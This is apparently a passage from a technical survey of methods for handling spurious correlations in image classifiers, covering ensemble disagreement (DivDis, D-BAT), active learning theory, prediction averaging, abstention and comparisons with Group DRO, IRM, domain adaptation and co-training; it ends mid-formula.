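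The second MNIST-CIFAR model may have followed the digit when the image contained a vehicle and reversed its answer otherwise. This rule would give 50% accuracy on the test images, which always contain a vehicle. Another possible explanation is that disagreeing about frogs gives the model little help in telling cars from trucks, because a picture of a frog has no correct answer in that task. Pagliardini and colleagues did not examine which features the model used, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

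Unlabelled images from other classes can be enough if the aim is only to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as D-BAT's unlabelled data, then tested them on CIFAR-100 images. Most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 0.7, while an ordinary deep ensemble gave many above 0.9. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the models disagree because they use different features or because they have learned to recognise images from outside the five classes.

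### Making the missing examples

If suitable unlabelled photos are unavailable, a generative model might produce them. A diffusion model turns random noise into images by removing the noise step by step. In *Shortcut Bias Mitigation via Ensemble Diversity Using Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models only on source images in which the features were completely correlated, and found that the models still produced new combinations of those features.

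One dataset consisted of coloured shapes in which colour, orientation, size and shape all predicted the label. The other consisted of faces, with age, ethnicity and gender as the predictive features. The generator's usefulness depended on how long it was trained. After very little training, it produced many new combinations of features, but the images were poor, and after a great deal, it reproduced the source data almost perfectly, including the correlation between features. It was useful between about 10 and 100 passes through the data for the shapes, and between about 450 and 800 for the faces.

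Scimeca and colleagues then trained ensembles of 100 networks to disagree on the generated images, using five disagreement losses. For comparison, they repeated this with real images in which the features were uncorrelated. Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks relied mainly on colour for the shapes and on ethnicity for the faces. The ranges below cover the five losses.

| | Coloured shapes | Faces |
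|---|---|---|
| Networks that left the main feature, real images | 1–16% | 6–38% |
| Networks that left the main feature, generated images | 4–11% | 2–23% |
| Average source accuracy, no disagreement loss | 100% | 92% |
| Average source accuracy, real images | 73–87% | 80–87% |
| Average source accuracy, generated images | 76–92% | 76–84% |

The generated images worked nearly as well as real ones for the shapes and less well for the faces. With either kind of image, most networks kept relying on the main feature, and the rest usually switched to the next easiest, which was size for the shapes and gender for the faces. At most 2% of the networks in any ensemble relied mainly on shape. If shape had been the causal feature, a user would have had one or two suitable networks out of 100.

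The fall in source accuracy is a more serious problem, because a network that no longer fits the source data is not a valid hypothesis. Scimeca and colleagues classed each network by the feature that best matched its predictions on test images, so a poorly trained network could count as having stopped relying on the main feature. *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported a larger shift. With one of the losses, 46% of the networks stopped relying mainly on ethnicity, but average source accuracy fell from 93% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%.

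In the later experiments, Scimeca and colleagues still used some real uncorrelated images to set the weight of each disagreement loss, so a user with only source images would need another way to choose these weights.

Altering the source images is simpler than generating new ones. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* trains heads to disagree on blurred satellite images. Blur was chosen after comparing several alterations on five independently trained networks. The networks' averaged prediction had an entropy of 0.08 on clean images, 0.10 after a quarter turn, 0.65 with added noise and 0.75 with strong blur. Blur also keeps the main colours and the rough layout of a scene.

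Training the heads to disagree made them better at detecting unfamiliar images. Three networks of the same architecture, each with five heads, separated familiar satellite images from an unfamiliar aerial collection with an AUC of 97.1%. Without the disagreement loss, the AUC was 95.1%, and a deep ensemble of five full networks reached 94.8%. With another architecture, the gain over the deep ensemble was only 0.3 points.

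Blurring an image of a cow on grass does not create a conflict between the animal and the background. Both still indicate a cow, so a head that predicts "camel" is wrong whichever feature it uses. The heads also share a network that is frozen during this stage, so disagreement cannot make the network learn new features.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, used no separate or altered images at all. Their method trains models to disagree on labelled training examples that the ensemble finds hard. It multiplies D-BAT's penalty for each example by the weight

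(ensemble's loss on the example) / (average loss in the batch)²

If the average loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.4. The average weight in a batch is one divided by the average loss, so the pressure to disagree is weak early in training and grows as the models improve. To save computation, the method compares only one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network. These savings made the method practical on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

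On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos difficult for image classifiers, a single network was 37.9% accurate. Averaging 50 ordinary networks gave 38.8%, and averaging 50 diversified ones gave 50.6%. Diversity clearly improved accuracy, but these figures don't show that different models had learned different features.

In one version of the ensemble, the five models gave five different answers to almost every image, including ordinary ImageNet photos. At least four of the models must have been wrong each time, and counting the different answers could not identify unfamiliar photos. A second version, tuned to detect images of unfamiliar classes, gave an average of 1.4 different answers to ordinary photos and more than 4 to photos of unfamiliar classes.

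Hard training examples can expose a spurious feature only if its correlation with the label is incomplete in the source data. The hard examples then probably include the few cows on sand, and disagreement about those is useful. If the correlation is complete, the source data contain no such photos, and the hard examples are hard for other reasons, such as a wrong label or an animal half hidden by a fence. Rubinstein and colleagues did not test this because ImageNet has no planted spurious feature.

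### When labelled data can identify the causal feature

A different way to escape the counting argument is to collect labelled data from several places where the spurious correlation differs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, worked out when this is enough to identify the right features and when an algorithm can find them in reasonable time. Their setting differs from that of DivDis and D-BAT in several ways:

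| | DivDis and D-BAT | Zhou and colleagues' theory |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | One source distribution | Several known environments, all labelled |
| Unlabelled target data | Required | Not used |
| Where the spurious correlation changes | Between source and unlabelled target data | Between the labelled environments |
| Model | Neural networks | Linear relations with Gaussian noise |
| Result | Several hypotheses, from which the user chooses | One set of invariant features |

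Each input has d dimensions. In k of them, the invariant part, the relation to the label is the same in every environment. The other d − k dimensions are spurious. In the case that Zhou and colleagues analyse most fully, the spurious part in environment e is

X_sp = μ_e Y + noise

where Y is the label and μ_e gives the strength and direction of the spurious correlation. With cows and camels, μ_e might be large for photos from farms and deserts and close to zero for photos from zoos. If μ_e is the same everywhere, no amount of data can identify the invariant part. The source data for DivDis and D-BAT come from a single environment, so on their own they provide no variation in μ_e. Unlabelled target photos can show that animal and background come apart, but without labels they don't show which of the two still goes with the label.

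If μ_e varies in every spurious direction, the invariant part is identifiable except in rare cases where effects cancel exactly. This condition requires at least d − k + 1 environments, so ten spurious dimensions require 11. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

Zhou and colleagues also derive how many examples each environment must supply. The critical number is proportional to

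k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments and γ measures how much the spurious features differ between them. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. The formula assumes that the environments differ enough in every spurious direction. The main synthetic experiments used four environments and 16 spurious dimensions, so they fall outside this condition, which would require 17 environments. They still showed the expected trend, as the share of invariant features that the method correctly selected rose from 20% to 100% when γ increased from 0.1 to 0.6.

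Even an identifiable feature may be too hard to compute. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with one invariant direction that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of examples, but no polynomial-time algorithm can. The construction needs only two environments. The proof assumes that a related problem, finding a hidden predictive direction that involves only a few input variables, is hard. Other hardness results support this assumption but do not prove it.

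This hardness result applies to the worst case. Zhou and colleagues also describe easier cases, such as problems where simple correlations between each feature and the label reveal which features change across environments. They include Waterbirds and CelebA among these. The proof therefore gives no reason to attribute the failures of DivDis or D-BAT on Waterbirds-CC to computational hardness. The spurious correlation does not vary in the Waterbirds-CC source data, so there is no variation for any algorithm to learn from.

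## What should be done with the examples on which the models disagree?

Most people don't have labelled data from many environments, but they can often get labels for a handful of target photos. The photos worth labelling are those on which the hypotheses disagree. If nobody can supply labels, a system can average the hypotheses' predictions, or abstain and pass the disputed photos to a person.

### Asking for labels

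If two hypotheses make the same prediction for a photo, such as one of a cow on grass, labeling the photo cannot help choose between them, because the label counts equally for or against both.

This principle is much older than DivDis. It comes from active learning, in which the learning algorithm chooses the examples for a person to label. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, start from the version space V, the set of hypotheses that fit every label collected so far. The inputs on which members of V differ form what later authors call the region of disagreement:

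DIS(V) = { x : h(x) ≠ h′(x) for some h and h′ in V }

A label from outside this region rules out no member of V. If the labels contain no errors and V contains the true rule, members make mistakes only inside the region, so no member's error rate can exceed the region's probability. As the region shrinks, fewer random examples fall inside it, so labelling random examples becomes less efficient. Cohn and colleagues therefore draw unlabelled examples at random but ask for labels only inside the region.

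Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the task is to find a boundary on a line from 0 to 1. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the standard comparison, in which an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels if the examples are random, but only about log(1/ε) if they are chosen, because each chosen label can halve the remaining interval. An error of 0.001 therefore takes roughly a thousand labels with random examples and ten with chosen ones.

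For most models, nobody can compute the version space V. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed a substitute, which is to draw a committee of hypotheses at random from V and ask for the label of an input that splits the committee in half. With a large committee, each answer rules out about half of V. That is one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) proved that two members can be enough. If their queries always gain at least a fixed amount of information, the error falls exponentially with the number of queries.

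The benefit may come late, though. When Seung and colleagues simulated a simple linear classifier, choosing examples with a committee of two did hardly better than choosing them at random until there were more labels than weights. A deep ensemble is also a poor substitute for a random draw from V, since simplicity bias can make every member classify by background. The members would then agree on a cow on sand, and the image would never be selected for labelling.

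Cohn and colleagues instead trained two networks to differ. Both trained on the labelled examples and on random unlabelled points, which were all marked negative for one network and all marked positive for the other. These invented labels counted for less as the networks fit the real ones better. Cohn and colleagues then asked for labels where the networks disagreed, and retrained both. When the task was to predict whether a power grid was secure, training on 500 random examples and 2,000 chosen this way gave an error of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples.

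They had also tried asking for labels wherever a single network was unsure. In one run, the positive examples filled two triangles, and the first random sample missed one. The network was confidently wrong about that triangle, so ten rounds of queries never explored it.

### What the disagreement coefficient bounds

The number of labels saved depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the remaining hypotheses approach the truth. The disagreement coefficient, a main topic of Hanneke's survey *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014), measures this. Let B(h*, r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the best hypothesis h* on at most a share r of examples. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r > 0, of

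Pr[ x ∈ DIS(B(h*, r)) ] / r

For a boundary on a line with evenly spread examples, hypotheses within r of the truth disagree only on an interval of width 2r, so the disagreement coefficient is 2. A small coefficient gives a low upper bound on the number of labels that disagreement-based algorithms need. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), which applies the coefficient to classifiers that may abstain, outlines the proof for labels without errors. The proof first bounds the number of labels needed to halve the region of disagreement, then counts how many halvings bring the error below ε. The total number of labels grows with log(1/ε) if the coefficient is finite.

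For the 1,000 target photos, the coefficient depends on which functions the user considers possible. It is 1 if the only possibilities are the animal and background classifiers. If every labelling is possible, then for each photo there is a hypothesis that differs from the truth on that photo alone, so the region covers all the photos even at r = 1/1,000. The coefficient is then 1,000, and the theory guarantees no saving. This is another form of the counting argument of Benoit and colleagues. Cohn and colleagues likewise warned that with a complex network, the region may cover almost everything until the network has already learned the rule.

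Experiments with modern networks suggest that choosing which examples to label, known as active learning, usually helps only a little. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found that it raised performance by 1–4% over random choice when labels were scarce, while altering the training images or also learning from unlabelled ones gave gains of up to 60%. Active learning still helped a little on top of those techniques. But their networks had to learn the task from the chosen labels, which is much harder than choosing between two classifiers that already exist.

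### How DivDis chooses a head

After training its heads to fit the source data and make independent predictions on target data, DivDis uses labels only to select one of them. Lee and colleagues give each unlabelled target photo x the score

Σ_{i≠j} | f_i(x) − f_j(x) |

where f_i(x) is the prediction of head i. They label the m photos with the highest scores, calculate each head's accuracy on them and keep the most accurate head. With two heads, the ranking depends on a single distance, as in these invented predictions:

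| Target photo | Head 1's probability of "cow" | Head 2's probability of "cow" | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Horse on sand | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Camel on grass | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Cow on sand in thick fog | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Cow on grass | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

One label is enough here. If the person labels the first photo "cow", head 2 is right and head 1 is wrong.

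Random labelling is simpler and can be done before training the heads, but it wastes labels when conflicting photos are rare. At a mix rate of 0.1, the chance that 16 random photos include no conflicting one is 0.9^16, or about 18.5%. In that case, the animal and background classifiers both score 16 out of 16. A 95% chance of including at least one conflicting photo requires 29 random labels.

Lee and colleagues also prove a general bound for random labels. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the gap in target error between the best head and the second best, and δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. Then

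m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

labels are enough. The proof requires every head's measured error to be within Δ/2 of its true error, since the best head then has to come first. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, bounds the chance that one head fails this requirement, and adding up the chances for all N heads gives the formula.

For two heads and δ = 0.05, the bound is 36 labels at a gap of 0.5 and 877 at a gap of 0.1. The second figure is much larger than the 29 labels calculated earlier because the bound also covers heads that make ordinary mistakes, which can make the worse head look better in a small sample. The bound doesn't apply to the photos at the top of the ranking, since those are not a random sample.

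### Tests with 4 to 128 labels

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 target labels on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, and gave two other methods the same numbers of labelled photos. One added conflicting photos to the source data and trained a network normally. The other, Deep Feature Reweighting, trained a network on the source data and then retrained only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Retraining the last layer used labels more efficiently than normal training, but DivDis with 4 labels beat both methods with 128. DivDis also used labels more efficiently than either method when it chose which photos to label at random.

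Unlike the other two methods, DivDis also learned from a large set of unlabelled target photos. This gave it an advantage, so the result supports the whole procedure rather than the ranking in particular. The MNIST-CIFAR test isolates the effect of the ranking better. In that test, one label from the top of the ranking was enough to find the better head, while random labelling worked with 32 labels.

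A user can sometimes choose between heads without any target labels. On MNIST-CIFAR, Lee and colleagues knew that the vehicle was the intended feature, so they could pick the right head from the Grad-CAM heat maps for a single source image. The heat maps for six more random images were just as clear. They suggest automating the comparison for datasets that already mark each object's outline. But the digit and the vehicle occupy separate halves of the image. Heat maps would help much less in distinguishing a head that uses an object's colour from one that uses its shape, because both features occupy the same pixels.

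### When the ranking misleads

The distance between heads is small for the cow in thick fog because both heads make uncertain predictions. The ranking therefore places photos that are merely hard to see near the bottom, as long as the heads' probabilities reflect that difficulty. It doesn't filter out the horse on sand, which has no correct label in this task. Any label a person gives that photo will count as evidence for one head and against the other.

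A wrong label matters most when there are few labels. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, choosing a head with a single label gives the wrong one 10% of the time. Using the majority of three labels reduces this to 2.8%, and the majority of five to 0.9%, if the errors are independent. They may not be, since people may make the same mistake on similar photos. DivDis is still less sensitive to wrong labels than the original version-space method, which permanently discards the correct hypothesis after one wrong label.

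Noise also limits how far active learning can, in theory, reduce the number of labels needed. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2017) points out that confusing labels can force an algorithm to request a label for every example, although it needs fewer when noise is low. According to *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010), the number of labels needed in the worst case must include a term equal to the best hypothesis's error times the number of unlabelled examples. With an error of 5% and 1,000 photos, that term is 50.

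The most serious failure can occur without any noise. Suppose head 1 predicts "cow" if a photo contains either a cow or grass, and head 2 predicts "camel" if it contains either a camel or sand. Both fit the source data, and they disagree on every conflicting photo, exactly as the animal and background classifiers do. But head 1 is wrong about camels on grass, and head 2 is wrong about cows on sand. If the 16 top-ranked photos all happen to show cows on sand, head 1 scores 16 out of 16 despite its errors on camels on grass.

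The two networks of Cohn and colleagues would tend to form such a pair, but this does no harm because both networks retrain on the new labels. DivDis keeps one of its heads unchanged, so it needs a head that is already right. A user can check for the problem before labelling any disputed photos, because in this pair head 1 predicts "cow" and head 2 "camel" on every disputed photo, whereas the animal and background classifiers disagree in both directions. Labelling some photos from each direction, or a random sample of all the disputed ones, gives a fairer test than labelling only the top of the ranking.

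### Averaging the predictions

Averaging the models' predictions needs no target labels, but it can do little for a conflicting photo when there are only two classes. If both models are wrong, their average is wrong too, and if they disagree, the average gives the more confident model's answer. With three or more classes, the average can be right even when every model is wrong.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with dogs, cows and camels. In the source data, each animal has its own background and its own fur. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and the other uses its shape and the fur. The test photo shows a dog with a camel's brown fur standing on grass, where the cows usually are:

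| Model | Score for "dog" | Score for "cow" | Score for "camel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The spurious features favor different wrong answers, so averaging the models' scores weakens each wrong answer, while both models contribute to the score of the correct one. This works even if each model still relies on its spurious feature, but the user can't tell from the result which feature is causal.

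Lin and colleagues turn this into a theory with three classes. After the shift, each spurious feature has a probability p of being reassigned to a random class. Two models each use two causal features and three spurious ones, with no overlap. One model fails if its three spurious features all point to the same wrong class, but for the pair to fail outright, at least five of the six must do so. The averaged model's error is

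2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729

At p = 0.9, the averaged pair's error is 2.7%. Lin and colleagues give a single model's error as p³/9, or 8.1%, which looks too low. Counting each tie as half an error reproduces their formula for the pair, but for a single model it gives 5p³/27, or 13.5%. If so, averaging helps more than they state.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches, each of which predicted the digit perfectly in the source data. Two networks that differed only in their random initialisation learned different subsets of the patches. At p = 0.7, the networks were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate, and averaging them raised accuracy to 78.6%. At p = 0.9, a more severe shift, the networks were 26.0% and 26.6% accurate, and their average reached only 29.3%. With a single spurious feature instead of 32, averaging gained very little because both networks had learned that feature.

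The D-BAT results fit this pattern. In Pagliardini and colleagues' experiments with unlabelled test data, the average of two D-BAT models was 1.2 points less accurate than the better model on Waterbirds. On Office-Home, which has 65 classes and no single planted feature, the average was 1.6 points more accurate than the better model.

### Calibration and reversed features

An average also depends on how confident each model is, and an overconfident model can dominate it. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) combine an ordinary model with one trained to avoid spurious features. To keep overconfidence from skewing the result, they rescale each model's scores before averaging the probabilities, so that its average confidence on held-out source data equals its accuracy there.

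Over 11 natural shifts, such as satellite images from new regions, the average did better than either model:

| Model | Source accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated average | 90.3% | 74.5% |

Their theory of when to expect this assumes balanced classes and two models whose outputs are independent once the true label is known. If both models are calibrated, the best way to combine them on source data is to add their scores on a logarithmic scale. After the shift, the sum is at least as accurate as either model if the spurious features are missing or weaker. If those features are reversed, so that they point to the wrong label, the sum's accuracy falls between those of the two models.

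For a cow in a barn, the background classifier has no grass or sand to go by, so it should be unsure and the average should follow the animal classifier. For a cow on sand, the background classifier is confidently wrong and can cancel the animal classifier's correct answer. Similarly, Hidayat found that plain averaging helped more when backgrounds were unfamiliar than when familiar backgrounds appeared with the wrong digits.

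Kumar and colleagues also tested three datasets with reversed features, including Waterbirds. On these, the worst-group accuracy averaged 61% for the ordinary models and 83% for the robust ones. Their reported overall averages imply about 75% for the combination, which is below the robust models alone. Calibration on source data cannot prevent this loss. If the background perfectly predicts the label in the source photos, the background classifier is always right on them, so its high confidence looks fully justified.

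Lin and colleagues found a related problem in a method that averages the weights, rather than the predictions, of a large image model before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The fine-tuned model was badly overconfident on shifted images, and calibrating it on source data did not fix this. They instead fine-tuned it with softened labels and blended images, which discourage overconfidence. Accuracy averaged over five shifted versions of ImageNet rose from 63.0% to 64.9%.

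### Abstaining

If two classifiers contradict each other with equal confidence, their average gives each label a probability of one half. A system can abstain on such examples. Suppose it averages the animal and background classifiers on the 1,000 photos. At a mix rate of 0.1, it abstains on the 100 conflicting photos and labels the other 900 correctly. At a mix rate of 0.5, it has to pass half the photos to a person.

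Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT produces flat predictions on unfamiliar images. They trained pairs of networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, using the digits 2 to 9 as unlabelled data. The test images were blends of the form

t · (image of a 1) + (1 − t) · (image of a 0)

with t between −1 and 2. The blend is an ordinary 0 at t = 0 and an ordinary 1 at t = 1, and everything else is unfamiliar. A good ensemble should have low entropy at those two points and high entropy elsewhere. Ordinary ensembles had high entropy only near the boundary between the two classes, where a single network is unsure too. Beyond the ordinary digits, they were confident about images that no longer resembled the training data. D-BAT pairs had high entropy there as well, and all the ensembles were about 99% accurate on ordinary digits.

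In the CIFAR experiment, D-BAT ensembles were much less confident than ordinary ensembles about images from unfamiliar classes, but only slightly less accurate on familiar ones. Ensembles of four D-BAT models scored 91.2% on the familiar classes, compared with 92.0% for ordinary ensembles. A third method, which switches off random parts of one network and compares the resulting predictions, scored 90.4% and was as overconfident on unfamiliar images as the ordinary ensembles.

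A flag shows that the models disagree about a photo, but not which model is right or whether any of the available labels is correct. The photo could show a cow on sand, which has a correct label, or a horse, which fits none of them. A person who sees only the average prediction cannot tell these cases apart, because it is spread evenly across the labels in both. It therefore helps to show each model's prediction and, where possible, its heat map.

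Examples that are not flagged for disagreement can still be misclassified. In the theory of Cohn and colleagues, a system never makes a mistake if it abstains wherever the hypotheses that fit the training data disagree, because the true rule is one of those hypotheses. But two trained networks are only a tiny sample of those hypotheses, and both may rely on the same shortcut.

Abstentions are also more common for some groups than others. If one model detects chest drains and another detects the collapsed lung itself, they disagree about untreated patients, who have a collapsed lung but no drain. Passing those X-rays to a radiologist is much safer than relying on the model that detects drains, but the system then gives no diagnosis for the patients who most need one.

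## How does disagreement compare with earlier approaches to robustness?

DivDis and D-BAT leave the choice between the animal and the background until after training. Most other methods try to train a single classifier that correctly labels a cow on sand, so they need the information for that choice before training ends. It can come from extra labels, several sources of data, or an assumption about which features to trust. The best method therefore depends largely on what the user knows and can collect.

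### Labelling the groups

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, requires a group label for every training photo, which here means recording the background as well as the animal. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the loss in the worst group:

max_g R_g(f)

where R_g(f) is the average loss of f on photos from group g. If 50 of 1,000 source photos are conflicting, a background classifier has an average error of only 5%. Its error on cows on sand is 100%, and Group DRO tries to reduce that figure.

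Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective often achieves little by itself. A large network can memorise the conflicting photos, which brings the training loss close to zero in every group, including the worst. They had to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

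| Dataset | Ordinary, standard settings | Group DRO, standard settings | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Early stopping made ordinary training much worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. A network that cannot fit every photo must make some mistakes, and the average loss is lowest if they fall in the smallest groups. Group DRO prevents this but lowers average accuracy by one to three points. Its larger drawback is the labelling it requires. With the chest X-rays, someone would have to suspect that drains matter and then mark them on every image.

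Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which retrains a network's last layer and needs group labels only for its small balanced set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They argue that an ordinary network has often already learned to recognise the animal but gives the background too much weight.

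They found good evidence for that on Waterbirds. A pretrained network that was then trained without any conflicting photos had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, almost as high as a network trained on birds without backgrounds (95.5%). On digits stacked with clothing, a new last layer could recover the clothing even though the original network had misclassified every image in its worst group. These results qualify the finding by Shah and colleagues that networks ignore the harder feature, since a network may represent a feature without using it. On MNIST-CIFAR, however, a new last layer recovered the vehicles well only if the source data had contained some conflicting images.

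Retraining the last layer cannot restore information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) therefore fits the new classifier on features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues shows how much the earlier layers can matter. On images whose shape and texture belong to different objects, a network trained on ImageNet classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

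### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses labelled data from several environments, such as farms and zoos, but doesn't need a group label for each photo. It learns features for which the same last layer is best in every environment. Suppose the background matches the animal in 90% of farm photos and 70% of zoo photos. A classifier that relies on the background should then be 90% confident on farm photos and 70% confident on zoo photos, which requires a different last layer for each environment. A classifier that recognises the animal can use the same last layer in both.

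Checking directly whether a last layer is optimal in every environment would take a lot of computation. The usual version of IRM instead measures how much multiplying the classifier's scores by a number slightly above or below one would change the loss in each environment, and penalises any change. The penalty is zero if making predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment.

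If the background matches the animal in every farm photo and every zoo photo, the background classifier also passes this test, so IRM does not favor the animal over the background. IRM therefore requires the spurious correlation to vary between the labelled environments, a condition that Zhou, Li and colleagues put into mathematical form.

### Matching source and target features

Domain adaptation methods use unlabelled target data, as DivDis does, but most are designed to make source and target data look alike to the classifier. DANN trains an additional classifier to tell source features from target features, and trains the main network to produce features that this second classifier can't tell apart. CORAL needs no additional classifier because it directly matches how the features vary together in the two sets.

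Neither aim favours features of the animal over features of the background. Suppose the source data has equal numbers of cows on grass and camels on sand, and the target set has equal numbers of all four combinations of animal and background. Half the photos in each set show grass, so features that record only the background already have the same distribution in both. Features that record both background and animal do not, because the target contains combinations that the source lacks. The network can therefore reduce the mismatch by discarding either one, and if the background is easier to learn, it will probably discard the animal. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same point about coloured digits, where a classifier that ignores shape is just as independent of the domain as one that ignores colour.

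One method in this family, maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), used disagreement in 2018. It trains two heads to disagree on target data, then trains the shared features so that the heads agree. The disagreement marks target photos that the features represent badly. MCD tries to remove this disagreement, whereas DivDis keeps it. Pagliardini and colleagues note that when the correlation is complete, the shared network may have dropped the harder feature before the heads begin to disagree.

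In January 2026, *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* compared these methods on a difficult task. The source data contained three of each dataset's four groups, and the target data contained only the fourth, such as the 56 waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy on the fourth group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
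| Ordinary training | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| CORAL | 50.9% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| MCD | 59.0% | 30.7% | 1.9% |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Robust adaptation, tuned with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Robust adaptation, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO, with labelled target data | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

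DANN did worse than ordinary training on two of the datasets, as expected from the argument about matching. The new method starts from an ordinary network and fits ten last layers, each to a different random sample of the source data. It then trains a classifier on the target photos against the least favourable mixture of the ten layers' predictions, while allowing the target features to shift slightly. The mixture matters only if the ten layers differ. If they all rely on colour, so does every mixture, which may be why the method achieved so little on coloured digits.

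The table has a serious weakness as a measure of robustness. Every image in a group has the same label, so a classifier that always answered "waterbird" would score 100% on waterbirds on land. The figures do not show how much accuracy, if any, the methods lost on the other three groups.

### Self-training and co-training

Self-training, in which a model learns from its own most confident labels, can reinforce a shortcut. A model that classifies animals by background will confidently label a cow on sand "camel" and then train on that wrong label.

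Co-training uses two models, each of which also learns from the other's confident labels. In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) gave the two models different built-in preferences. One model saw only the edges in each image, which forced it to rely on shape. The other, a network called BagNet, could look only at small patches, so it had to rely on texture and colour. On CIFAR-10, these preferences produced much more diversity than changing the random seed. The correlation between the two models' correct predictions was 0.14, compared with about 0.6 for two standard networks that differed only in their seed.

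Jain and colleagues then tested the models under a complete spurious correlation. In one task, they tinted each class's labelled images a different colour. In the other, the models predicted gender in CelebA, and the labelled portraits showed only blond women and non-blond men. The correlation was absent from the unlabelled and test images. The last row of the table refers to a standard network trained on the labels that the two co-trained models produced.

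| Model | Tinted images | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, self-trained | 17.6% | 71.6% |
| Patch model, self-trained | 13.5% | 64.9% |
| Edge model, self-trained | 57.3% | 85.7% |
| Patch model, co-trained with edge model | 55.3% | 91.4% |
| Edge model, co-trained with patch model | 57.7% | 89.6% |
| New network trained on their labels | 57.9% | 92.0% |

Self-training hardly helped the two models that could use the colour shortcut, while co-training substantially improved the patch model on both tasks. On the tinted images, though, the final network was no better than one trained on the edge model's labels alone (57.8%), so nearly all of the gain came from removing colour. On CelebA, the combination added about five points.

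Co-training uses the unlabelled photos to make models agree, whereas diversification uses them to make models disagree. Jain and colleagues' models benefit from learning from each other because one of them cannot easily detect the shortcut. The user has to know enough about the shortcut to build such a model. For example, edge detection removes colour but would leave a chest drain clearly visible. DivDis and D-BAT don't require this knowledge in advance, but the user needs similar knowledge later to choose between the hypotheses.

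### Looking for conflicting examples in the labelled data

If the correlation is incomplete, the labelled data contain a few conflicting examples, and several methods try to find them without group labels. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the training examples it misclassifies, and trains a second network with more weight on those examples.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 source photos are conflicting and that the first network has learned only the background, so it misclassifies exactly those 50. If each of them counts 19 times, they carry as much weight as the other 950 together, and the background classifier's weighted error rises from 5% to 50%. The animal classifier's error is still zero, so training strongly favors a second network that learns the animal.

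Learning from Failure trains two networks side by side. The first gives more weight to examples it already finds easy, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second weights each example by

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

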